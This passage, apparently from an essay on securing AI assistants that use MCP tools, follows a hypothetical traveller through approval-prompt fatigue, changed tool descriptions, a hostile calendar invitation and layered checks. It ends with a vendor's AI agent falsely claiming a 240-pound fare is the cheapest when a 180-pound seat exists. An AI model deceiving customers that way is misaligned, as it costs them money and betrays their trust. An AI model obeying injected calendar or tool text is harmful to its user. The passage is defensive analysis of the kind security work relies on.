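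Suppose Ana's host has 20 servers with ten tools each, and each tool's description changes twice a year. If the host asks her about every change, she gets 400 prompts a year, or about eight a week. If one of those changes is hostile, she will have learned from the other 399 that changes are harmless. If each server releases its changes together and the host shows one prompt per release, she gets 40 prompts a year, which she might read.

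The evidence that this happens with MCP is indirect. Bhatt and colleagues cite research on Android's permission screens and warn that requests for renewed approval need careful design. None of the tests above measured how people respond to repeated prompts, so the size of the effect in MCP hosts is unclear. This matters because the maintainers of MCP's official software rely on the review of tool calls to address changed descriptions.

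A confirmation prompt can fail even when the user reads it carefully. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that the confirmation feature in Agno, one of the frameworks they tested, lets the user check an action but not the description that led to it. A prompt works best when the user already knows the right answer, such as the passenger's name, but Ana can't judge whether a tool's new parameter is necessary. Data-flow rules can settle routine cases automatically and leave Ana only the exceptions.

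### Ana's booking with every check in place

Suppose Ana's assistant and the travel company use all of these checks, including those that exist only as proposals. The calendar server's name in the Registry matches the provider's domain, and its tool definitions match the hashes recorded when she approved them. The travel company's agent presents a current credential and proves it holds the right key. The company's own platform confirms that the approved account is serving the card. A scanner finds nothing suspicious in the tool descriptions or the card.

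The assistant sends the company Ana's name, the two dates, the cities and her limit of 250 pounds. The stranger's invitation is still in her calendar, but the rules stop it from changing the passenger or sending her appointments anywhere. Before paying, the assistant shows her the name, dates and price. She checks that they are correct and approves.

The company's agent then confirms the 240-pound flight as the cheapest available, although the company had a seat at 180 pounds.

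That false claim passes every check because the checks compare names, keys, texts and data flows with records or rules prepared in advance, none of which include current fares. Unless the assistant searches for fares elsewhere before it pays, Ana's only protection is her price limit, which caps her overpayment at 70 pounds but can't reveal the cheaper seat.
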